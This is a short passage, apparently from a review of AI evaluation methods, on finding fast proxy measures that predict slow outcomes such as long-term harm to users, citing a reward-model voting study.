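Chen and colleagues suggest looking for quick measures that reliably predict slow outcomes. To find one, researchers would have to run the slow study at least once, as Frick and colleagues did with six days of votes on reward models. For harm to users, researchers would have to follow people using more than one version of a model for months, and keep the older versions running long enough to compare them.
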